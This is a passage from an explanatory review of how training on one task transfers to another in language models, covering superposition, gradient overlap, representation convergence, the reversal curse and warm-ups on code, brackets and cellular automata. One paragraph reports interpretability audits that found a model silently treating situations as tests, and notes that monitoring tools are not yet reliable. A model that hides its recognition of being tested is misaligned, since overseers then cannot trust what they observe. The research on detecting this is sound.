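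Nick Cammarata, who helped find the image-model circuit that introduced superposition to the field, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. The circuit seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons, but no later neuron recovers the car feature from them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neurons' positive and negative sides have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on the cutoff for weak activations and the definition of a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time, which is consistent with Cammarata's view. A forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), notes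 that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether this holds for models with unpublished designs. The dispute matters for transfer because overlapping features would connect otherwise unrelated tasks.

### Features shared across languages and tasks

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can use the same features across languages. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three, while separate features for the prompt's language determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language, which shows that it was using these features. They also found that a feature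 that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active across tasks, both in plain sums and when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume's number.

These are selected examples, though. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing one prompt doesn't measure how much of an ability depends on shared features.

There is also evidence that later training reuses what pre-training built. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, also carry over from formal languages to English.

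Hope of a complete inventory of features has faded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing networks into parts and explaining how the parts interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and Anthropic needed help sooner with catching and explaining misbehaviour, especially as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

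*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. An accurate reconstruction shows that the description captured information in the activation, but the model may not have used that information, so the auditors checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools also don't give developers a list of features to consult before choosing training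 data.

### How a training step on one task changes another

Even without such a list, it is possible to state how transfer happens in a single training step. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of task A's loss, a vector with one number per weight that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_A$. A small change in the weights alters task B's loss by the dot product of that change with B's own gradient, $g_B$, so

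$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is $\eta = 0.01$, and the gradient of task A's loss is $g_A = (3, 1)$. If task B's gradient is $g_B = (2, -1)$, the dot product is $6 - 1 = 5$, and a step on A lowers B's loss by about 0.05. The gradients have opposite signs on the second weight, but the first weight contributes more to the dot product. If instead $g_B = (-1, 2)$, the dot product is $-3 + 2 = -1$, and the step raises B's loss by about 0.01.

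The sign can change during training because both gradients depend on the current weights. Take a single weight $w$, with losses

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 4)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 1)^2$$

The gradients are $w - 4$ for A and $w - 1$ for B. At $w = 0$ both are negative, so their product is positive, and training on A lowers B's loss from 0.5 to 0 as $w$ rises to 1. After that the product is negative, and each further step on A harms B. B's loss is back to 0.5 at $w = 2$ and reaches 4.5 at $w = 4$, where A's loss is 0. A researcher would therefore report positive transfer after testing the model at $w = 1$, but strong negative transfer after testing it at the end of the same run.

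The link with representations appears inside a single layer. If the layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient for one example is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. For an example from A and an example from B, the dot product of these gradients separates into two factors:

$$g_A \cdot g_B = (\delta_A \cdot \delta_B)\,(h_A \cdot h_B)$$

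The factor $h_A \cdot h_B$ measures how much the two examples' activations overlap. It is zero if the examples share no active features and the features are perpendicular, in which case learning from one example leaves the layer's output for the other unchanged. If the activations do overlap, the factor $\delta_A \cdot \delta_B$ determines whether learning from one example helps or harms the other. It helps when both examples need the same correction to the output and harms when they need opposite corrections.

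Superposition would make some of this transfer look arbitrary. The feature directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the plane have a dot product of −0.5. A correction learned when only feature 1 is active therefore also changes the output when only feature 2 is active, half as strongly and in the opposite direction, even if the features have unrelated meanings.

For a full model, one has to add up the products over all layers and average them over many examples. The formula also leaves out the curvature of the loss, so in the single-weight example it gives a drop of 0.4 in B's loss for a step of size 0.1 from $w = 0$, while the actual drop is 0.32. Most developers use training methods that rescale each weight's gradient, and the formula then needs the same rescaling. The more serious limit is that the gradients are known only at the current weights. Measuring whether the next step on A would help B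 takes little compute, but the answer may be different thousands of steps later.

### A shared signal in 25 reasoning tasks

If different tasks produce similar activations, a probe trained on one should work on another. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using 25 tasks, from arithmetic to spotting sarcasm, and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model every question twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. Then they patched activations from the reasoning, one token at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. The model answered correctly with 17% of these patches in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

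Each task had its own linear probe, trained to tell activations that would lead to a correct answer from those that would not. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On new questions from the same task, the probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. When tested on the 24 other tasks, the probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 task pairs, for both models.

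| Where the probe was tested | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same reasoning type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different reasoning type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The count of 587 overstates the overlap, since even a score of 0.55 beats chance. Llama's probes scored only 0.55 to 0.63 when they moved between arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. But tasks had more in common within a type of reasoning than between types, which is the pattern shared representations would produce.

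In a further experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas computed a direction for each question from its average successful and average failed activations, then rotated the answer-only prompt's last activation to point that way. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% it reached by writing out its reasoning. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The directions that helped were specific to individual questions and were built using the correct answers, so they may have partly encoded the answers themselves. The tasks share a detectable sign that an activation will lead to a correct answer, but apparently no single direction that produces one. The experiment also left the models' weights unchanged, so it doesn't show that training on one of these tasks would improve another.

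### When a pre-trained representation suits a very different task

Several theoretical papers are about what a representation must preserve for a new task to be easy. Meng and colleagues start with the set of tasks that someone may want to do later. They treat two inputs as equivalent if they have the same answer in every task in the set, and a useful representation must distinguish any two that aren't equivalent. If the only future task is to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, a representation may merge four-star with five-star reviews. If another task is to predict the number of stars, no classifier built on that representation can be right about all of them. Adding tasks can only add distinctions to preserve, which is a problem for a general model because its future tasks are open-ended.

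Performance on the source task doesn't show which distinctions a representation has kept. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of image representations whose source scores differed by less than 0.004 on average. The one in each pair whose training also preserved extra distinctions scored 0.17 higher on new tasks with few labelled examples. In a related test with plentiful labels, the advantage shrank to 0.02 and could have been due to chance. The argument about distinctions also applies to text, though the numbers may not, because these are image models.

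Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) proved in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations* that a language model with a low pre-training loss can still perform poorly on a downstream task, even a simple one. One reason is that the loss barely depends on improbable words. Suppose the true probability of a word is $10^{-5}$ and the model assigns it $10^{-10}$. This adds only about 0.0001 to the loss, but it shifts the model's internal score for the word by 11.5, enough to cause errors in a classifier that relies on that score. The other reason is that the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities as −8, −10 and −11, but a classifier that checks whether the first score exceeds 1 works only on the original set.

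Wu and colleagues then gave conditions under which the guarantee holds. The downstream task must not depend on very improbable words, and the representation space must contain an "anchor vector", which can be used to estimate the overall level of the scores and correct for the shift. They found evidence of such vectors in real pre-trained models. Their guarantee covers two-way classification that depends on a small set of words, such as judging sentiment. It is unclear how much of this would apply to writing a proof or a program.

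Transfer can also depend on how much the source task specialises the representation. In simplified networks, *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) found that when pre-training strongly reshapes the features, fine-tuning needs few examples only if the target overlaps substantially with the feature learned from the source task. If the source feature is $(1, 0)$, a target along $(0.8, 0.6)$ would benefit, but a target along $(0, 1)$ would not because it has no overlap. With little source data, strong reshaping can overfit the representation and cause negative transfer. According to *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), some downstream tasks generalise better from a representation with few dimensions, while others need the detail that many dimensions preserve.

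These conditions depend on properties of the representation and the target that someone has to measure, not on how similar two tasks look to a person. This is consistent with Krishna and colleagues' finding that dataset similarity did not predict gains on word problems.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If all capable models learned roughly the same representation, measuring one of them might be enough to predict transfer in the others. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) found that better models have more similar representations, even across different designs and between models of text and models of images. To explain this, they proposed that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of the one reality behind all the data.

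Two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, so one compares how each model arranges the same inputs. A nearest-neighbour measure checks whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close in the other. If the two nearest neighbours of "cat" are "kitten" and "dog" in one model and "kitten" and "lion" in the other, the overlap for "cat" is one half. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the distances at once. With the activations of the two models in matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per input and each column centred on zero, it is

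$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means the two arrangements match up to rotation and scale.

The choice of measure matters a great deal. Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues saw a clear trend only with nearest neighbours, and a very weak one with CKA. Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. After they corrected for this, the trend in CKA disappeared, but some agreement remained about which inputs are close neighbours.

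Usama and Chang found that pairs of untrained models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. If CKA measured a shared model of reality, training should have raised it. They concluded that much of the apparent convergence comes from the models' similar designs.

Cárdenas Piepereit found the same reversal in one pair of small models and computed a nearest-neighbour measure alongside it.

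| Measure, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training made the two models look almost unrelated when measured by CKA, but three to six times as similar as before when measured by nearest neighbours. The likely cause is that trained models have a few extremely large activations, which dominate CKA because it is built on squared values. So the figures of 0.864 and 0.612 are good evidence that CKA is a poor test of the hypothesis, and weaker evidence that the hypothesis is wrong. But one pair of models and a couple of dozen word pairs are too few to settle the question.

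Similar representations also don't imply similar computation. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Except in mathematics, the models' representations were more similar on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a network to translate one model's activations into another's. For the three pairs of chatbot-style models, the translated activations identified the right question among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. But inserting them into the second model while it was writing had a significant effect in only one of the three pairs, where 7 of 30 attempts succeeded.

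Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, support part of the claim by explaining when convergence should occur. They invented pairs of languages whose sentences have the same abstract structure but different words and low-level grammar, then worked out what an ideal next-token predictor would have to compute. It must work up from the words to the abstract structure, then back down to the next word. The representations of a sentence and its translation should therefore be most similar in the middle layers and less similar near the input and output. Small transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, including separate models each trained on only one language. Olmo 3 also showed it on English and Polish. In this account, the models share the structure common to their data, which is a more modest claim than convergence on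 reality.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity from alignment, which matters more for transfer. Two languages are similar if the model arranges their sentences in the same pattern, and aligned if it also encodes the same meaning along the same direction. Suppose a model encodes favourable sentiment along $(1, 0)$ in English and along $(0, 1)$ in French. Reviews in the two languages are arranged in the same pattern, so a similarity measure would score them highly. But a classifier trained on English reads only the first coordinate, which contains no information about sentiment in French, and by the gradient formula a training step on English would leave French unchanged in that layer. In the experiments, alignment appeared when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Changed coordinates may also explain why probes trained on a base model often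 fail on its fine-tuned version. Patrick Leask and Noura Al Moubayed (2026) traced some of these failures to simple transformations of the representation, and found that it had changed less than other methods indicated.

Qwen and Gemma transferred differently after training on the same mathematics problems, and this could happen even between models whose representations had strongly converged. The gradient for task B depends on the errors a model still makes, and two models with similar representations can make different errors.

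### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can answer both "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" and "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts like this one. When the training text gave the name first, the models could produce the description from the name but not the name from the description. Given the description, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry on real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time.

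It is hard to say whether such a model represents the fact. When the prompt contains the name, the description is readable and the model uses it, but when the prompt contains the description, the model behaves as though it had never seen the fact. The weights store a one-way association from the name to the description rather than a statement that the model can use in either direction.

Next-token prediction explains why learning "A is B" barely helps a model answer the reverse question, which asks for A given B. Training on "A is B" makes the tokens of B more probable after A, but no part of the loss directly makes A more probable after B. The reverse question would improve only if its gradient had a positive dot product with the gradient from the forward sentence, and the results suggest that this product is close to zero for newly learned facts. A person would expect almost perfect transfer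 between the two tasks because they have the same content.

The models can usually reverse "A is B" when it is in the prompt, because both names are then in the activations at once. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found the same contrast between prompting and fine-tuning in a later Gemini model. Fine-tuning generalised better when they first had the model write out inferences such as the reversed statement and added them to the training data.

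GPT-4's 33% is not a reliable estimate for current models. Their training data often contains well-known facts in both orders, and the standard example, Tom Cruise's mother, has appeared in many discussions of the reversal curse. Models that reason at length before answering can also list likely candidates and check each one in the order they learned. But they still learn by predicting the next token, so a fact that appears rarely and always in the same order should remain hard to retrieve in the reverse order. It is unclear how often the newest models fail this way, and a fair test would have to teach them invented facts, as Berglund and colleagues did.

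## Transfer from code, formal languages and other human languages

In the reversal curse, training on one sentence does not carry over to another with the same content. But a model can learn English faster after training on strings of brackets, which have no content. In most of the experiments below, researchers chose the pre-training data and could compare models that differed only in the source task. Their results are some of the best evidence on what two tasks must have in common for training on one to help with the other.

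### Code

Many researchers have suspected that code in the pre-training data improves reasoning about subjects beyond programming. An early experiment seemed to confirm this. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and Python code with an existing text-only model of the same size. The code model scored higher on all six tests, which included legal and scientific questions.

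But code was not the only difference between the two models. The code model trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion. They also had different vocabularies and numbers of attention heads. Some margins were also tiny. On the logic test the models scored 40.9% and 36.4%, a difference of one question if the test had 22 questions, as the scores suggest. Other early studies compared pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, but Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama also had more training in total.

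Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the effect of code from the effect of more data. They trained models of 374 million parameters from scratch, with five random seeds for every mixture. In one setting, code replaced text. The total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code, $m$, rose from 0 to 90%. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half of the data, so the total in billions of tokens was

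$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{132}{1-m}$$

As a control, they trained further models with the same amount of extra text in place of the added code.

They then fitted a straight line to the scores on each test as the share of code rose. The table gives the slopes as the change in percentage points from no code to all code. Added code never exceeded half of the data, so the actual changes in the last two columns were about half as large.

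| Test | Code replaces text | Code added to text | Extra text added instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning sentences with new structures into formulas | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +12.1 | +39.7 | not reported |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 | not reported |
| Meaning of a root that several words share | −9.3 | −4.9 | not reported |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |

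For the formula test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on sentences where phrases such as "on the mat" described only objects, then tested it on sentences where the phrases described subjects. According to the fitted lines, accuracy rose from 16% without code to about 24% when added code made up half of the data. The share of formulas with balanced brackets barely changed, which suggests that most of the gain came from assigning words to the right roles rather than from practice with the brackets in code.

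The arithmetic gains grew with the number of digits. When code replaced text, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. Adding code produced a larger gain, but this is harder to interpret because there was no text-only control, so some of the gain may come from more training. The test is also multiple choice, and the wrong options in one example include "banana" and "house", so a model could gain points by recognising what an answer looks like.

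Scores on general knowledge fell even when Petty and colleagues added code without removing any text, so missing text can't explain the loss. A small model may have limited room for facts once it also has to predict code. The cause is less clear on the passive test because extra text lowered scores too, although models with added code still did worse than those with added text. Over a large set of multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code significantly widened the spread of the effects, making models better at some tasks and worse at others, but the average effect could have been due to chance. Petty and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Aryabumi and colleagues, with models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters, also found losses in world knowledge.

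Code differs from text in many ways. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested which ones matter by damaging or rewriting code in 13 ways and fine-tuning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version. Some changes left the layout intact, such as renaming a variable to `var_4` or moving comments to the wrong lines. Others altered the structure, such as deleting all spaces and line breaks. Structural changes hurt performance more, especially on mathematics and programming tests.

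Yet pseudocode and flowcharts, which Waheed and colleagues also count as structural changes, often worked as well as real code on tasks other than code generation. A numbered list of the same steps in plain English generally did worst. Code with absurd comments, such as warnings about aliens, remained competitive. So exact syntax seems to matter less than an explicit layout of steps, branches and loops.

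These were fine-tuning experiments, and the pre-training data may well have included both code and pseudocode. Fine-tuning on the altered versions could therefore have brought out abilities the models already had. The overall benefit of code was also modest outside mathematics and programming. One of the two training mixtures that contained code gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks, but with only four conditions in the comparison, one of these two would come out best on about half of the tasks by chance.

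### Nested and crossing brackets

Formal languages are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, and unlike code, they have no comments or variable names containing English words. One simple rule is that every bracket must be closed, starting with the most recently opened, as in `([{}])`. After `([{`, the next token can be `}` or another opening bracket, but not `]` or `)`. To predict well, a model has to track which brackets are open and in what order. English has a similar nested structure. In "The keys that the man lost are rusty", "are" has to agree with "keys", and the clause between them contains another subject and verb, "man" and "lost".

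In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on formal languages before ordinary pre-training. They expected a formal language to help if it had nested or crossing dependencies like those of human language and if transformers could learn its rule well enough to apply it to strings longer than those in training. The language that helped most allowed brackets of different types to cross, as in `([{])}`. Crossing dependencies are rarer than nested ones in human languages, but they occur in Swiss German, for example.

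In the main comparison, models with 160 million parameters trained briefly on a formal language and then on 665 million tokens of web text. Control models started with random strings, extra web text, or no warm-up. Thirty million tokens of crossing brackets lowered the final loss more than the same amount of extra web text. Random strings raised the loss, so not every warm-up helps. A language in which the second half of each string copies the first, as in `123123`, also failed to lower the loss, although copying requires memory too. Longer training on brackets eventually became harmful.

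The researchers also tested grammar by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to "Only Bill would ever complain" than to the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". Each of the four formal languages, including the copying language, improved accuracy on such pairs, while extra web text did not.

A one-billion-parameter model trained only on web text reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained first on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer, and did better on grammar. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. But 1.63 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size, since a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. The experiment shows faster learning early in training, but it doesn't establish that a developer would save a third of a full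 run.

To test whether part of the benefit came from simple statistics, such as how often one bracket follows another, Hu and colleagues generated strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. These strings all worked less well than the original bracket language, though those that matched longer patterns worked better. Local statistics may therefore account for some of the gain, but the full rule added more.

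To see whether the model kept using what it had learned, the researchers looked for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They continued to train the whole model on English, then disabled the other half. The remaining heads predicted English and judged grammar better than either the disabled half or random sets of the same size. They did not match the full network, and accuracy fell more on word forms than on sentence structure. This is stronger evidence for a shared representation than a higher score alone, because the same parts of the network contributed to both tasks.

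### Procedural data and cellular automata

Brackets resemble grammar, but *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also used tasks with no obvious connection to language, such as sorting a list of arbitrary symbols or removing its duplicates. For example, given "Z C B T A", the correct output for the sorting task is "A B C T Z".

The researchers first tested very small transformers on isolated skills. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at retrieving one item from a list of 30 pairs from about 10% to 98%, while training on a simple automaton helped most with one form of addition. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence removed these gains, so they depended on the order of the symbols and not just their frequencies. With 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, larger models reached the usual loss using 55% of the original data for web text, 67% for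 code and 86% for mathematics. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also showed gains.

A cellular automaton produces a different kind of abstract sequence. It is a row or grid of cells that all change together, each following a rule that depends on its neighbours. For example, in a ring of five cells, the rule might be that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from `00100`, the ring becomes `01010` and then `10001`. Someone who sees enough steps can work out the rule and predict the next step.

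*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 12 by 12 grids in which each cell had one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights computed each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers cut every grid into blocks of four cells, turned each block into a token, and wrote out the grids in order. Each sequence used a new random network and therefore a new rule. To predict the next token, the language model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

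A warm-up on 164 million automaton tokens lowered the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 4% to 6% on web text, mathematics and code. Perplexity was also 5% lower than after a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, a difference of about 0.05 in the loss. All the models in that comparison later trained on billions of tokens of web text, so the ordinary-text warm-up just added more of the same kind of data, and the result doesn't imply that automata could replace text. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller or less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the improvement on one programming test was not statistically significant.

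| Warm-up data | Warm-up tokens | Main training data | Tokens saved at equal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing brackets | about 30 million | 1.63 billion tokens of web text | 33% |
| Operations on lists | 2.1 million | 655 million tokens of web text | 45% |
| Operations on lists | 2.1 million | 1 billion tokens of code | 33% |
| Operations on lists | 10.4 million | 1.6 billion tokens of mathematics | 14% |
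| Cellular automata | 164 million | 98 billion tokens of web text | about 38% |

The models and datasets differ too much to rank the kinds of warm-up from this table. The last row is the most relevant to large-scale training, because that model had three billion parameters and was trained on more than 30 tokens per parameter.

### Where the benefit sits and how long it lasts

Besides its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. After the automaton phase, Lee and colleagues reset either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers to random weights. Resetting the attention layers removed more of the benefit. On web text, keeping the trained feed-forward weights hurt performance, perhaps because they had stored patterns specific to automata.

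By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that transferring attention layers gave most of the benefit for pure code, while transferring feed-forward layers gave most of it for natural language. With only the feed-forward layers transferred, their model needed 42% of the original web text to reach the usual loss, compared with 55% when they transferred the whole network. The two papers used different abstract data, so which layers are useful may depend on the source as well as the target. Neither result supports a general rule that attention layers learn reasoning while feed-forward layers store facts.

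*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, September 2026) examined how long such benefits last, using a different abstract task. The researchers first trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters to track a stack, a list from which "pop" always removes the newest item. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the stack contains A and C. They then pre-trained the models on educational web text and fine-tuned them on questions that require several facts to answer.

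The warm-up used about 1% of the pre-training tokens and raised the score on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points out of 100. The gains were mostly on questions where one step needs the answer from the step before, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Questions that compare separate facts did not consistently improve. With the warm-up, the loss on web text was about the same in the smaller model and slightly worse in the larger one, so a developer who chose warm-up data by its effect on loss would have missed the benefit.

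For the smaller model, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning from several points in pre-training, up to 2.7 billion tokens of text, and the advantage remained at every point. The stack phase helped less when they moved it to the middle of pre-training, and didn't help at all when they moved it to after pre-training. This fits the gradient account of transfer, in which the effect of a training step depends on the weights at the time. Shinnick and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *Logic before Language*, which found benefits after about 400 tokens of text per parameter. All of these experiments used far less text than the trillions of tokens that current general models train on.

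### Other human languages

Two human languages have far more in common than English and a formal language of brackets, but transfer between them is harder to isolate because pre-training data usually contains both. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) kept the target task the same across languages. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages, with the same steps in every language and names and numbers that could vary. They tested open models on the resulting 30,000 matched problems.

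They modelled the log-odds of a correct answer roughly as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{features} + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{language}} + u_{\text{problem}} + u_{\text{model, language}}$$

The features include the model's size, the number of web pages in the language and the language's grammatical distance from English. Each $u$ is what the features leave unexplained. For Estonian, $u_{\text{language}}$ is the remaining difficulty for models in general, and $u_{\text{model, language}}$ is how much better or worse one model does than expected from its general strength and the language's difficulty.

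After model size, the amount of web text in a language had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation added 0.77 to the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 68%. The same increase in distance from English lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. Larger models and models that reason before answering had smaller gaps between languages with a lot of web text and languages with little, but size and reasoning helped little in languages that are grammatically far from English.

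The researchers then left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the others. The mean error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and 6.0 for a particular model's score on that language. The language features explained 92% of the variance in $u_{\text{language}}$ but only 23% of the variance in $u_{\text{model, language}}$.

Suppose model A scores 80% in Danish and 60% in Estonian, while model B scores 60% in both. The average drop is 10 points, but A loses 20 and B loses none, so the average is of limited use to a developer working with one model. Testing on ten templates in the new language reduced the error in predicting a particular model's score to 4.2 points. Some errors were much larger. Apertus-70B, an open multilingual model, scored 23% in English, although its size and the features of the language implied 75%.

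Training data is one likely reason for the differences. The Olmo models' pre-training data is about 90% English, and the average gap between English and other languages was 41.7 points for Olmo 2 and 25.0 for Olmo 3. EuroLLM's pre-training data is about 50% English, and its gap was 7.0 points. The models also differ in post-training and age, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Enevoldsen and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary the training data, so their results don't measure transfer, which would require comparing performance with and without training on a source. A good score in Danish may come from Danish training data and have little to do with English. The strong effect of web text suggests that direct training in a language still matters a great deal. Answer format also explains part of the gap between languages. The test required the final answer in a marked box,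 and models did so 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% in Marathi.

In some languages, models were already at a disadvantage when picking the numbers out of the problem, and the disadvantage grew at the intermediate calculations and again at the final answer. This suggests that mathematical ability transfers only partly between languages, rather than that models merely misread some of them. However, early mistakes also carry forward, which would produce some of the same pattern.

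Studies that do vary the training languages find that transfer depends on which languages are paired. Enevoldsen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chang and colleagues, which found that adding multilingual data helped more when the added languages had similar syntax. *ATLAS*, the 2025 study that gave individual languages their own transfer terms, measured how much each of 38 languages helped the others. Languages that shared a script or family tended to help each other most, and the benefit was not always equal in both directions.

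### Shared structure or shared surface content

Abstract structure shared by the source and target, such as the need to track open items, could explain these results, and so could shared surface content, meaning words, symbols, facts and formats. Surface content can't explain the gains from procedural data or automata, because the two training phases shared no vocabulary. Both groups of researchers discarded the vectors for the abstract tokens before training on text.

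The gain from a warm-up seems to come mostly from how it arranges the weights, and in small part from the size it gives them. Size was a plausible explanation because Pratt had found that size alone could determine whether a copied network learned. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and accuracy fell sharply. When Shinnick and colleagues ran a similar test on an artificial chain-following task, the shuffled weights kept some of the benefit.

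Predicting which structure will help is much harder. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, where "pop" removes the oldest item instead of the newest. The input sequences were identical, and a queue requires just as much tracking, but models trained on it answered questions worse than models with no warm-up. Following a chain of facts may have more in common with a stack than with a queue, but nobody had a theory that predicted the result.

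Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, directly tested whether matching structure helps, using a model that reads molecules as text. In the notation, nested brackets mark branches and pairs of digits, which may cross, mark rings. Pretraining on bracket tasks helped the model learn the notation faster at first, but the advantage soon faded. Pretraining on reversing sequences helped most in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, lowering the error by 4.8%, although reversal has no obvious counterpart in the notation. A task's resemblance to the target was therefore a poor guide to its final benefit, though the ranking of the tasks may not be reliable because the test used only about 4,000 molecules and three random seeds.

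Surface content explains other results better. Training on brackets cannot teach a model facts such as how many legs a horse has, and adding code lowered scores on questions of that kind. When human languages share a script, the model can reuse tokens between them. Even grammatical distance from English is partly a surface measure in Enevoldsen and colleagues' data, because it correlates strongly (0.8) with the number of tokens a model needs to write the same text. An account that fits all of these experiments would have to include both structure, which helps a model learn certain operations, and content, which supplies the knowledge and vocabulary to apply them to.

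Researchers can nearly always find a "shared structure" to explain transfer after seeing a positive result. Lee and colleagues offer a version of this explanation that could be tested beforehand, based on how far a standard compression program shrinks each kind of data. Code shrinks to about 32% of its size, and the automata that helped most with code shrank to between 30% and 40%. Web text shrinks to 60% to 70%, and it benefited most from automata that stayed above 50%. They found this match in the same experiments that suggested it, so the next test would be to measure a new target's compressibility and use it to choose the automata before training.

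## What post-training adds and how far gains in mathematics carry over

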